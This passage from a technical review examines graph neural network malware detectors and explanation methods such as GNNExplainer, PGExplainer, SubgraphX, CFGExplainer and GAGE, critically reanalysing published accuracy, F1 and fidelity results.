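Those graph features only summarize the call graph. HiGraph, a dataset released in 2025, keeps much more detail by putting a CFG inside every function of the FCG, as MalGraph does. It contains nearly 600,000 FCGs and over 200 million CFGs from Android apps. *HYDRA* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 499,981 of these apps, dating from 2012 to 2022, to test a GNN designed to cope with drift. About one in ten counted as malicious, meaning that at least 15 antivirus engines had flagged it.

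HYDRA averages the blocks of each CFG into one vector per function, then applies GIN to the FCG. Every month it receives correct labels for a small number of the previous month's apps and predicts labels for the rest. To bring old and new malware into the same region, training moves the embeddings of apps with the same label closer together, whatever year they come from. The updated model is then tested on the following month's apps.

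One task used initial training data from 2012 and test data from 2013–2015, while the other used training data from 2016 and test data from 2017–2022. Chen and colleagues also ran the same procedure with a plain neural network and Drebin features, a standard list of an app's permissions, components and suspicious calls. This comparison is a useful but imperfect test of what the graphs add.

| Test years | Labels per month | Malware missed, graphs | Malware missed, Drebin features | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, Drebin features |
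|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 50 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 0.75% | 1.60% |
| 2013–2015 | 400 | 33.3% | 43.2% | 0.72% | 1.31% |
| 2017–2022 | 50 | 32.8% | 34.4% | 0.62% | 1.87% |
| 2017–2022 | 400 | 28.4% | 27.7% | 0.56% | 1.61% |

In 2013–2015 the graphs clearly helped. In 2017–2022 they cut false alarms by about two thirds, which is valuable when 90% of apps are harmless. In that period they caught slightly more malware with 50 new labels a month, but slightly less with 100, 200 or 400. The two versions differ in node features and network type as well as in their use of edges, so the improvement may not come from structure. In both periods HYDRA missed more than a quarter of the malware, even with 400 new labels a month.

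The paper's F1 scores make HYDRA look better than its error rates do. With 50 labels a month in 2013–2015, HYDRA has an F1 of 94.8%, while HCC, a leading competitor, has 71.3%. But HCC missed 40.5% of malware against HYDRA's 38.7%, and its false alarm rate was 0.96% against 0.75%. Those differences are too small to produce a 23-point gap. The error rates imply that HCC's figure is the F1 for malware alone, while HYDRA's is an average over both classes in which harmless apps have nine times the weight. Measured for malware alone, HYDRA would score about 73% and HCC about 71%.

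A detector that never raised an alarm would score about 85% on the weighted scale. A version of HYDRA trained on data from 2012 and never updated did only slightly better in 2015, scoring 86.6%.

The same scale understates the effect of obfuscation. Chen and colleagues erased the features of randomly chosen CFG blocks to imitate a malware author who disguises the code inside functions. With half the blocks erased, the share of malware missed rose from 39.5% to 64.5%, while F1 fell from 94.8% to 90.7%, which they describe as graceful degradation.

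Chen and colleagues tested the two levels of the graph separately on unfamiliar malware families. They left each of eight families from Drebin, an older malware collection, out of the initial training in turn, then gave the model ten labelled apps from the new data. The full model had an F1 of 94.4%, compared with 92.7% using only the FCG and 84.1% using only the CFGs, so the FCG contributed more to detection. The FCG-only version missed 3.2% of the malware, while the full model missed 6.1%, so the FCG-only version's lower F1 must come from extra false alarms. Replacing GIN with a GCN lowered F1 to 82.8%, a much larger drop than removing the CFGs caused. With MalGraph, by contrast, Ling and colleagues had found that the second level mattered more than the type of layer.

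Chen and colleagues also looked for shortcuts directly, using the explainer GNNExplainer on 314 correctly classified apps from these families. They deleted the part of each graph that the explainer had marked as important and measured how much the prediction changed. The average change was 0.06 for a model trained only on the old data and 0.22 for HYDRA. They take the low figure as a sign that the model trained only on old data relied on spurious correlations.

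That is possible, but a small change could also mean that GNNExplainer marked the wrong code, or that the graph contained a second copy of the same evidence. A model that relied on a single start-up routine would show a large change if that routine were deleted. When the team kept only the marked part, HYDRA did worse than the older model, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.49.

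## Experiments on finding a small subgraph that keeps the verdict

Suppose a detector flags the toy program as malicious and still flags it when we keep only the XOR loop and the block that sends the data. Those three blocks are then sufficient for the verdict. Many explainers search for a subgraph that is much smaller than the program but gets the same verdict from the network. A real program has too many subgraphs to try them all, so explainers differ mainly in how they narrow the search.

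Three widely used explanation methods, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, come from research on molecules, social networks and artificial graphs. Herath and colleagues designed a fourth, CFGExplainer, for malware and tested it against the other three.

### GNNExplainer: a new mask for every graph

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the network's prediction. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a subgraph $G_S$ with node features $X_S$, the objective is

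$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\ X = X_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted class and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 100% and highest when it gives all classes the same probability. The first term doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the explainer only has to minimise the second, which measures the network's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph. If the loop and the sending block alone give a 90% probability of malware, the entropy is 0.33. If B1 and B5 alone give 50%, it is 0.69, the maximum for two classes.

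Taken literally, this formula has a flaw. A subgraph that made the network 99% sure the program was harmless would have an entropy of only 0.06 and beat both of the others. The version that Ying and colleagues actually optimise avoids this by using the probability of the class $\hat{y}$ that the network originally predicted:

$$\min_{M}\ -\log P\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\ X\big)$$

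$A$ is the adjacency matrix and $M$ is a matrix of adjustable numbers. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The result is a mask that can weaken any edge without deleting it.

The toy program has five edges, so only five of the mask's weights matter. The explainer starts with arbitrary weights, runs the detector on the weakened graph and uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the probability of the original verdict rises. Two penalties keep the total weight small and push each weight towards 0 or 1. After many rounds, the explainer drops the edges with low weights, and the remaining edges form the explanation. A second mask can hide a feature, such as the number of calls, in all blocks at once. The explainer has to learn new masks for each program.

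*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that GNNExplainer's objective concerns sufficiency. It doesn't test whether the verdict would change without the subgraph. If the program contained a second copy of the loop, GNNExplainer could correctly report either one.

An edge mask also has limited influence on some malware detectors. The second formula leaves all the node features in place, so B3 can still contribute its arithmetic to the readout after losing all its edges. Someya and colleagues' classifiers lost only about one point of macro-F1 without any edges. In such a detector, the mask could change a great deal while barely affecting the verdict, and the surviving edges would explain little about why the detector reached it.

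The explanation may also consist of several disconnected pieces, because the readout collects information from the whole program. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest piece when the explanation ought to be connected, as in chemistry. In malware, this could discard the function that sends the data because it is far from the one that scrambles it.

### PGExplainer: one network that predicts the masks

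Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keep the same objective but train a single network to predict masks for any graph. For an edge from block *i* to block *j*, this network takes the two blocks' embeddings, $z_i$ and $z_j$, and produces one number:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i ; z_j]\big)$$

MLP is an ordinary multi-layer neural network, and the brackets mean the two embeddings are placed end to end. A high $\omega_{ij}$ makes the edge more likely to be in the explanation. During training, PGExplainer repeatedly draws a random subgraph from these probabilities and checks whether the detector still gives the same answer.

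A yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient, so the training replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1 - \epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the edge from B2 to B4 has $\omega$ = 2, which gives it an 88% chance of being kept. At a temperature of 0.1, a draw of 0.5 gives the edge a weight of almost exactly 1, and a draw of 0.05 gives it a weight of almost 0. At a temperature of 1, the same draws give weights of 0.88 and 0.28. A lower temperature therefore brings the weights closer to those of a real subgraph, but a higher one gives smoother gradients.

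The loss is the cross-entropy between the detector's original prediction and its prediction for the random subgraph, summed over many draws and training graphs. After training, PGExplainer needs only one pass over the edges of a new graph. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

PGExplainer trains on many programs, so it can learn patterns that recur across a malware family. However, it depends on the detector's embeddings, which mix information from neighbouring blocks. It could therefore learn to pick the edge from B1 to B2, which reliably leads to a loop, without picking the loop itself.

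### SubgraphX: removing one node at a time

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, search among connected subgraphs instead of scoring edges separately. Their method, SubgraphX, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The search starts with the complete graph and deletes one node at a time, keeping only the largest piece if the graph splits. A pass ends when the subgraph is small enough. Early passes favour rarely tried deletions, and later ones return to deletions that led to good subgraphs.

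To score a subgraph, SubgraphX estimates its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another:

$$\mathrm{Score}(G_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f\big(S_t \cup \{G_i\}\big) - f(S_t)\Big)$$

Each $S_t$ is a random group of nearby nodes, meaning nodes within as many steps as the detector has layers, and $f$ is the probability the detector gives to the original class. For the XOR loop, SubgraphX might draw the group containing only B4. It then runs the detector once with the features of B2, B3 and B4 present and once with only those of B4, setting all other features to zero. The difference in $f$ is one sample, and the score is the average of $T$ samples.

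On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, SubgraphX took an average of 77.8 seconds per explanation. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after about six minutes of training. But SubgraphX's explanations were better, since deleting them changed the predictions about three times as much as deleting those of the other two methods.

The number of detector runs grows quickly with the size of the graph. Yuan and colleagues considered 12 possible deletions at each step and drew 100 samples for each, with two detector runs per sample, or 2,400 runs per step. Shrinking a CFG from 7,352 blocks to a fifth of that, one block at a time, takes 5,882 steps. A single pass with these settings would need about 14 million runs, and Yuan and colleagues made 20 passes for each molecule.

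### CFGExplainer: scoring blocks, then pruning them

CFGExplainer scores blocks instead of edges. It first trains two small networks together. One is a scorer, which takes the embedding that the detector computed for a block and gives the block a score between 0 and 1. CFGExplainer multiplies each embedding by its block's score, so a block with a score of 0.1 keeps only a tenth of its strength. The other network is a surrogate classifier, a stand-in for the detector's own final stage, which receives the weighted embeddings and tries to name the class that the detector chose. The loss is

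$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log Y_i[C_i]$$

where *m* is the number of programs in a training batch, $C_i$ is the detector's class for program *i*, and $Y_i[C_i]$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to that class. Suppose the surrogate gives the right class a probability of 0.6 for the toy program, which means a penalty of 0.51. If raising B3's score from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the probability to 0.8, the penalty would fall to 0.22, so training raises the score. Nobody has to label any block as important.

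This loss does not reward low scores. The surrogate could classify well with every block's score near 1, and training lowers a score only if that improves the surrogate's classification. GNNExplainer, by contrast, explicitly penalizes large explanations. CFGExplainer's scores can rank the blocks of a program, but a score of 0.9 has no meaning by itself.

Once the scorer is trained, CFGExplainer starts pruning the graph. With a step size of 10%, it scores all the blocks, removes the lowest-scoring tenth, recomputes the embeddings for the smaller graph and scores the remaining blocks again. It repeats this until only a tenth of the blocks are left. Recomputing the embeddings matters because each one includes information from nearby blocks. Removing B5, for example, changes B4's embedding and may change its score. The analyst receives a ranking of all the blocks and a series of nested subgraphs.

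### Keeping a fifth of the blocks

Herath and colleagues believed that their 2022 study was the first to explain how GNNs classify malware. They used 1,056 CFGs from the dataset that Yan, Yan and Jin had assembled for MAGIC. It was the only dataset they could obtain that had both the graphs and the original programs. They used 88 graphs from each of 11 malware families and one harmless class. A three-layer GCN assigned programs to the 12 classes with 98% accuracy.

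Each explainer then selected part of every graph, and the GCN classified that part. The area in the table summarises accuracy over all subgraph sizes, from no blocks to all of them, and its best possible value is 1.

| Explainer | Accuracy with 10% of blocks | Accuracy with 20% of blocks | Area | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52.4% | 70.6% | 0.80 | 3.9 |
| PGExplainer | 19.0% | 33.9% | 0.51 | 6.4 |
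| SubgraphX | 15.9% | 19.5% | 0.48 | 127.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 10.5% | 16.7% | 0.49 | 42.8 |

CFGExplainer scored much higher than the other methods. Its lead over PGExplainer may be wider than reported, because PGExplainer's published scores for the 12 classes average 29.5% at the 20% size, not 33.9%. Results varied between families. A fifth of the blocks was enough to keep the verdict for 96.4% of Swizzor programs but only 45.0% of Sdbot programs.

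The GCN no longer assigned the right class to nearly three in ten of CFGExplainer's subgraphs. Such a subgraph isn't a sufficient reason for the verdict, however plausible its code looks. An analyst can easily check for this by running the GCN on the subgraph before reading it, and can ask for a larger one if the class has changed.

Guessing among 12 equally common classes would be right 8.3% of the time, so all four explainers beat chance at the 20% size. But a random fifth of a program's blocks might also beat chance, and Herath and colleagues didn't test random selections. The three older explainers might not have beaten random selections by much, since their areas are almost exactly the 0.49 that would result if accuracy rose in a straight line from 0% with no blocks to 98% with all of them. CFGExplainer's area of 0.80 is much harder to attribute to the number of blocks alone.

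The comparison may also have favoured CFGExplainer. The test fixed the share of blocks, which CFGExplainer scores directly, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges. A few high-scoring edges scattered over a program can touch many blocks without joining them into one connected subgraph. CFGExplainer also rescores the remaining blocks after each round of pruning, which would probably help the other methods too. Herath and colleagues don't report the settings they used for the older explainers. SubgraphX, in particular, may have had to run with a much smaller search than the one that worked on molecules.

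The test also may not have completely removed the other blocks. In the published pseudocode for CFGExplainer, pruning a block deletes its edges but leaves its features in the input. A standard GCN connects every node to itself, so these features could still reach the classifier. If that happened, the 70.6% would measure the effect of disconnecting four fifths of the blocks rather than removing them.

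A fifth of the largest graph is about 1,470 blocks, which would take an analyst more than 24 hours at one minute per block. The ranking helps because the analyst can start at the top, but the smallest subgraph in the experiment had a tenth of the blocks, or 735 in that graph, so the results don't show whether the first 20 blocks are any better than the next 20.

The times depend on the software as well as the methods. GNNExplainer and SubgraphX took roughly 100 to 160 times as long per graph as in the experiment on molecules, while PGExplainer took about 19,000 times as long. The hardware differed, but a slowdown of that size would make sense if the software reserved space for every possible pair of blocks. Even at 3.9 minutes each, one machine could produce only about 370 explanations a day. Gradient-based explainers may need less computation, as *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks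 for Cyber Malware* found when it compared them with methods that alter the graph.

### Blocks that identify a family without being malicious

CFGExplainer learns from class labels, so it favours blocks that help distinguish the 12 classes. These blocks may be shortcuts, such as a compiler's start-up routine that only one family contains. The GCN would probably still predict the right family from that routine alone, so the explanation would pass the test without containing any malicious code.

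This may not be a fault in the explainer, because the GCN itself may rely on the shortcut. But the test can't distinguish this case from one in which the GCN recognises password theft. Swizzor's 96.4% could mean that its harmful code is concentrated in a few blocks, or that all its samples share some distinctive boilerplate.

CFGExplainer preserved the verdict for 73.5% of harmless programs when it kept only a fifth of their blocks. A program is harmless only if none of its code does harm, and a fifth of the blocks can't show that. The GCN must therefore have learned some feature that it treats as a sign of a harmless program. It may also have learned to recognize each malware family by features that have nothing to do with harm.

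The GCN's design could make such signs easier to use. A single dense layer receives the embeddings of all 7,352 nodes in each padded graph. If that layer has separate weights for each position in the node list, as the fixed size suggests, a verdict can depend on a block's position as well as its contents. Two samples built from the same source code would have similar blocks in similar positions, so the GCN could recognise them by their layout.

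Herath and colleagues also don't say whether they trained CFGExplainer and PGExplainer, the two explainers that learn from many graphs, on the same programs they later explained. If they did, part of CFGExplainer's advantage could come from memorizing which blocks had worked for each program. GNNExplainer and SubgraphX work from scratch on each graph, so they can't benefit in this way.

### Reading the chosen blocks

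Herath and colleagues read the top fifth of the blocks in 11 to 15 samples from each malware family to find out whether they contained malicious code. They first looked for suspicious instructions and then used calls to Windows functions to work out what the program was doing. The table lists the patterns they published and adds ordinary uses of the same kinds of code.

| Pattern | Where they found it | Ordinary uses |
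|---|---|---|
| The register EAX changes right after a function call | 9 of the 11 families | Compilers reuse EAX constantly |
| XOR with a constant or a different value | 6 families | Checksums, encryption, flipping bits |
| Instructions that do nothing | Bagle and Vundo | Aligning code, leaving room for patches |
| Threads that pass data between a pipe and the network | Ldpinch | Remote administration tools |

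The first pattern is the weakest. EAX holds the value that a function returns, so Herath and colleagues suggest that changing it straight after a call may be an attempt to manipulate the result. In their example from Bifrose, the program calls `Sleep`, which pauses it, and then loads a new value into EAX. But `Sleep` doesn't return a value, so there is no result to manipulate. In the Swizzor example, the change follows a call to `SEH_prolog`, a helper routine that Microsoft's compiler adds to set up error handling. The same routine appears in much legitimate Windows software.

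XOR is a better clue, but its meaning depends on context. Herath and colleagues explain that programs often XOR a register with itself as a quick way to set it to zero. They treat XOR with a constant or another register as possible encryption. In their example from Lmir, the code XORs a byte with an entry from a stored table, which could well be a decoding routine. Their example from Swizzor is XOR with the constant FFFFFFFF, which flips every bit of a 32-bit number and is also the last step of CRC-32, a common checksum.

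Instructions that do nothing also occur in harmless programs, but Vundo's code contains several in quick succession, including one that exchanges a register with itself. Compilers rarely produce such a sequence, so it is reasonable to interpret it as deliberate obfuscation.

The strongest evidence comes from Ldpinch, malware that steals login details. Among its top blocks, Herath and colleagues found the calls `CreatePipe`, `CreateThread`, `ReadFile`, `send`, `recv` and `WriteFile`. One thread reads data from a pipe, a channel between two processes, and sends it over the network. Another receives data from the network and writes it to a pipe. Together, these calls would let someone control the computer remotely. Legitimate remote administration tools do the same, but an analyst who found this behaviour in a supposed screensaver would have good reason to worry.

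However, Herath and colleagues didn't describe the top blocks of harmless programs or the blocks that CFGExplainer rejected for comparison, so it isn't clear that suspicious patterns were more common in the chosen blocks. Some would turn up by chance in any large selection. If one block in 200 contained an XOR that doesn't just set a register to zero, a random fifth of the largest graph would contain about seven such blocks, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand.

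Someone could make the comparison fairly easily by counting each pattern in the top fifth of the malware's blocks, in a random fifth of them and in the top fifth of the blocks in harmless programs, ideally without knowing which set was which. Herath and colleagues have already published the chosen subgraphs for their malware samples, which are part of the material needed.

The GCN's input also lacked the information needed to identify most of these patterns. Each block was represented by 12 numbers, such as the counts of calls, arithmetic instructions and constants. There was no separate count for XOR or for instructions that do nothing, and no function names. The GCN may have responded to features that often accompany the suspicious code, such as many calls in one block, but it can't have recognised Ldpinch by the function names that Herath and colleagues found so informative. Their reading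 shows that CFGExplainer can lead an analyst to interesting code, but not that this code affected the classification for the same reason it interests the analyst.

### GAGE: searching with a genetic algorithm

*GAGE* (Saqib, Fung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different search and a graph with more detailed features. It argues that existing explainers struggle with malware because a malicious file also contains a lot of harmless code, which can mislead them. *PAC-X* (Saqib, Fung and Charland) makes the related point that attackers deliberately hide malicious intent among benign features.

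Their graph still has one node per block, but they encode the instructions with PalmTree, a language model trained on assembly code. An autoencoder trained on 0.8 million blocks then compresses each block, taking the order of its instructions into account. Each edge has four yes-or-no features, which record, for example, whether it stays within a function or leads to another one. A classifier with this input could respond to an XOR, unlike the GCN that Herath and colleagues explained.

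GAGE itself is a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. Each candidate explanation is a list of edges. The algorithm runs the classifier on every candidate, keeps the best ones, combines pairs of them into new candidates and makes random changes. It repeats this for a set number of generations. The best candidate is the one whose class probabilities are closest to those of the full graph:

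$$\mathrm{Fitness}(G_d, G_p) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(P_i - C_i)^2}$$

$P_i$ is the probability of class *i* for the full graph $G_p$, and $C_i$ is its probability for the candidate $G_d$. A lower fitness value is better. Suppose the full toy program has a 95% probability of being malicious and a 5% probability of being harmless. A candidate with only the two edges of the loop might get 80% and 20%, for a fitness of 0.21. Another candidate, with the edges from B1 to B2 and from B4 to B5, might get 40% and 60%, for a fitness of 0.78. The loop candidate survives to the next generation. If a random change then adds the edge to B4 and the probabilities become 93% and 7%, the fitness improves to 0.03.

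This approach needs no gradients, and an edge is either in a candidate or out of it. Saqib's slides on the same work, *GAGE*, give a reason to avoid partial changes. Slightly altering an instruction's encoding, say from (2.8, 6.1) to (1.4, 3.9), may give numbers that correspond to no instruction. But GAGE has no more information than the other explainers about which code is malicious. Any set of edges that reproduces the probabilities gets a good score, even one from a compiler's start-up routine. Saqib and colleagues give no running times, so it isn't clear how the search compares with CFGExplainer's 3.9 minutes.

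The experiments with GAGE used 1,799 malicious Windows programs from six families and 612 harmless ones. The graphs were fairly small, with 546 blocks and 3,567 edges on average. The reported accuracy was 87% for GAGE and 83% for CFGExplainer. These figures measure how well the classifiers sorted whole programs, not how often an extracted subgraph kept its class, so they aren't comparable with the 70.6% in the earlier experiment.

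Saqib and colleagues calculated a "robustness score" for the explanations, based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets of data are. They described each subgraph by its average node features and by counts such as its number of edges, then compared the subgraphs from two classes. Over 20 pairs of classes, GAGE averaged 0.93 and CFGExplainer 0.62.

These averages are given as 92.67% and 61.82%, but the score isn't a percentage, since some individual values are almost 2. The score also depends strongly on the number of subgraphs. With one subgraph per class, most of GAGE's scores were close to 2. With five, GAGE still did better than CFGExplainer, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.34. But five subgraphs per class is a very small sample, and the published scores for four and five subgraphs are identical in every row, which suggests an error.

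A high score means that explanations for different families differ, not that they are correct. Randomly chosen subgraphs might also differ between families whose programs differ, but Saqib and colleagues didn't test this. The two methods also worked on different kinds of graph, so the better score may come from the richer node features rather than the genetic algorithm.

Unlike Herath and colleagues, Saqib and colleagues also looked at explanations for harmless programs. In malware, the blocks GAGE selected contained XOR operations, loops that rotate bits, unexplained constants and many `MOV` instructions. In harmless programs, the blocks contained orderly code for handling errors, managing memory and checking a "security cookie", a value that reveals whether something has overwritten part of the program's memory. They conclude that GAGE finds markedly different code in the two groups, but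 they support this with selected examples and don't count how often each pattern occurred in either group.

Several of these signs seem to come from the compiler. `MOV` is among the most common instructions in any Windows program. Microsoft's compiler adds the error handler and the security cookie as standard, and malware built with it would have them too. Saqib and colleagues consider a jump to `DllFunctionCall` suspicious in the Gamarue family, but this function belongs to the Visual Basic runtime, and ordinary Visual Basic programs also use it. Someya and colleagues' classifier without edges seemed to confuse a family with Visual Basic in a similar way.

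The two manual readings conflict on the same kind of code. Herath and colleagues listed an instruction after `SEH_prolog` as suspicious in Swizzor, while Saqib and colleagues treated error-handling code as typical of harmless software. Both could be right about their own classifiers if the programs in each dataset came from different compilers, but the code would not explain in either case why a program is malicious.

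Saqib and colleagues also tested GAGE on MUTAG, a set of molecules that chemists have labelled as mutagenic or not, because they had no correct answers for malware to check it against. GAGE highlighted chlorine and hydrogen in a mutagenic molecule, which they count as a success because halogens such as chlorine occur in many mutagenic compounds. The slides give carbon and fluorine for a mutagenic example, and their list of atom types doesn't include hydrogen.

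Earlier studies had accepted different answers on molecule datasets of the same name. Ying and colleagues counted both carbon rings and two nitrogen groups, NH₂ and NO₂, as correct. Yuan and colleagues praised SubgraphX for finding the carbon rings. Luo and colleagues accepted only the nitrogen groups, arguing that carbon rings occur in both classes and so can't distinguish them. If researchers can justify such different parts of a molecule with 20 or 30 atoms, they can probably justify almost any selection from a thousand blocks.

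## Tests of whether explanations are faithful and stable

Malware datasets label whole files, so researchers seldom have a correct explanation to compare with the one they are testing. They can still test whether an explanation matches how the detector reached its verdict. If an XOR loop is the reason for a verdict, for example, deleting the loop should change the verdict, and keeping only the loop should preserve it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it passes tests like these, and stable if it stays much the same after a trivial change to the program.

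### Fidelity and the characterization score

Fidelity+ is the change in the detector's output when the explanatory subgraph is removed, and Fidelity− is the change when only the subgraph is kept. A high Fidelity+ means that the detector needed the subgraph. A low Fidelity− means that the subgraph was enough by itself. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines both with probabilities:

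$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big)$$

$G_i$ is the graph of program *i*, $S_i$ is its explanatory subgraph, and $f$ is the probability of the class the detector chose for the whole graph. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* uses another version, which measures the share of programs whose verdict changes instead of probabilities.

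The characterization score combines the two measures in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{Char} = \frac{2 \times \text{Fidelity}^+ \times (1 - \text{Fidelity}^-)}{\text{Fidelity}^+ + (1 - \text{Fidelity}^-)}$$

The harmonic mean of Fidelity+ (necessity) and 1 − Fidelity− (sufficiency) is low if either part is low. For example, a Fidelity+ of 0.9 and a Fidelity− of 0.9 give a score of 0.18, because 1 − Fidelity− is 0.1. A more general formula lets researchers weight necessity and sufficiency differently.

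The table shows three invented malicious programs. The detector calls a program malicious if its probability is above 0.5.

| Program | Whole graph | Explanation removed | Explanation only | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Verdict changes on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.15 | yes |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.08 | yes |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.02 | no |

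In the probability version, Fidelity+ averages 0.38 and Fidelity− averages 0.08, which gives a characterization score of 0.54. In the changed-verdict version, Fidelity+ is 0.67, Fidelity− is 0, and the score is 0.80. Program 2 counts fully towards Fidelity+ in the changed-verdict version because a small drop took it past the threshold, while Program 3 adds nothing despite a drop of 44 points. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable, although papers use the same names for both.

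Fidelity+ also penalises correct explanations of redundant code. An explanation that names one of two interchangeable scrambling loops gets a characterization score of zero, because removing one loop does not change the verdict.

### Explainers that use gradients

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn which edges to keep. Gradient explainers instead score edges by giving each one a weight of 1 and calculating how the detector's output would respond to a small change in that weight.

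Saliency, the simplest method, scores each edge by the size of the gradient of the output with respect to that edge's weight. It requires only one forward and one backward pass through the detector, but it can miss an edge whose effect has levelled off. For example, if the malware score is twice the weight of the edge from B2 to B3, up to a maximum of 1, it reaches 1 when the weight is 0.5 and then stays there. At the full weight of 1, a small change has no effect, so saliency gives the edge a score of 0, even though deleting it would take the malware score from 1 to 0.

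Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the real input. If the baseline is a graph with every edge switched off, the score of edge *e* is

$$IG_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha g)}{\partial g_e}\, d\alpha$$

where *g* is the list of edge weights, all equal to 1, and α rises from 0 to 1. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, exactly the effect of deleting the edge. With many edges, the scores add up to the difference between the output with all edges on and the output with all edges off. That total can be right even if the credit for individual edges is wrong.

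At each ReLU, guided backpropagation passes positive gradients back through the network and replaces negative ones with zero, so it hides evidence against the verdict. Suppose an edge feeds two units, one that adds 2 to the malware score and one that subtracts 3. Strengthening the edge lowers the score by 1 overall, but guided backpropagation ignores the subtraction and gives the edge a score of 2.

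*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis* (Warmsley, Waagen and colleagues, 2022) compared explainers on the CFGs of real malware. Gradient methods needed less computation than perturbation methods, which alter the graph and observe how the output changes. The gradient methods also did better on measures such as fidelity and sparsity, the share of the graph that an explanation leaves out. The difference in computation is easy to understand, since SubgraphX, a perturbation method, can need millions of detector runs for one large CFG. The better fidelity is more surprising, because a plain gradient ranked the XOR block joint last in the toy network. Integrated gradients would have ranked that block correctly, because it gives exactly the true contributions in a linear network with a baseline of zero.

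### Five explainers on one malware detector

Shokouhinejad and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in their 2025 consistency study. Their detector, a three-layer GCN, had an accuracy of 94.74% and an F1 score of 96.82%. Always answering "malicious" would give an accuracy of about 81% and an F1 score of about 89%, because the dataset, which the team describes as "balanced", contains 2,146 malicious programs and only 510 harmless ones.

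The sources of the programs are a bigger concern. All the harmless programs came from DikeDataset and all the malware from the other two collections, so a model could classify every program correctly just by recognising its collection. Graph size may be a clue. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* uses a smaller selection from the same three collections, in which the BODMAS graphs average 63,226 blocks and the harmless graphs 9,059. On that selection, the GCN from the consistency study was 86.54% accurate, compared with 62% for always answering "malicious".

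Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, saliency, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. They used each explainer to rank the edges of every graph, kept between 5% and 95% of the edges, and measured the GCN's accuracy on what remained. Integrated gradients did best, followed by the other two gradient methods, then PGExplainer, then GNNExplainer. The gradient methods also had the highest Fidelity+ and the lowest Fidelity−. These results agree with the comparison by Warmsley and colleagues.

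Accuracy on a subgraph is hard to interpret because most of the data is malware. If the GCN called every small graph malicious, it would be right about 81% of the time whichever edges the explainer chose. Fidelity− has a similar weakness, because most programs would keep their original verdict. Fidelity+ would expose this, since removing the explanation would rarely change the verdict either. A random ranking of edges would have been a useful baseline for all three measures, but the study didn't include one.

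### Growing one connected subgraph

The usual way to turn a ranking of edges into an explanation is to keep those with the highest scores. In a large CFG, these edges are often scattered over many disconnected pieces. Shokouhinejad and colleagues point out that the GCN was trained on connected graphs and may handle such fragments badly. Their alternative, Greedy Edge-wise Composition (GEC), starts with the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring remaining edge that touches the subgraph.

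Suppose an explainer gives the toy program's edges these scores:

| Edge | Score | Among the top three | Chosen by GEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 to B3 | 0.9 | yes | first |
| B4 to B5 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| B3 to B2 | 0.7 | yes | second |
| B2 to B4 | 0.3 | no | third |
| B1 to B2 | 0.2 | no | no |

The top three edges form two separate pieces, the loop and the exit. GEC can't add the edge from B4 to B5 until it is connected to the loop, so it adds the edge from B2 to B4 instead. The result has a lower total score, but it shows an analyst how the program gets from scrambling the data to sending it.

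GEC improved accuracy for every explainer. With GNNExplainer, it nearly doubled accuracy whenever the subgraph kept less than 90% of the edges. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, accuracy with GNNExplainer's top edges alone must have been little more than 50%, far below the 81% from always answering "malicious". The GCN must have labelled many fragments of malware as harmless.

The edge scores didn't change, so the way the team assembled GNNExplainer's explanations caused much of its poor result. It's also unclear how much the scores contributed to the improvement. A connected subgraph grown from a random edge might have done nearly as well, because it too would look more like the graphs the GCN had trained on.

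GEC can miss evidence that is spread out across the graph. If one function scrambles the data and a distant one sends it, GEC can include both only by adding all the edges on a path between them, and it may reach its edge limit before it gets to the second function.

### Merging two rankings

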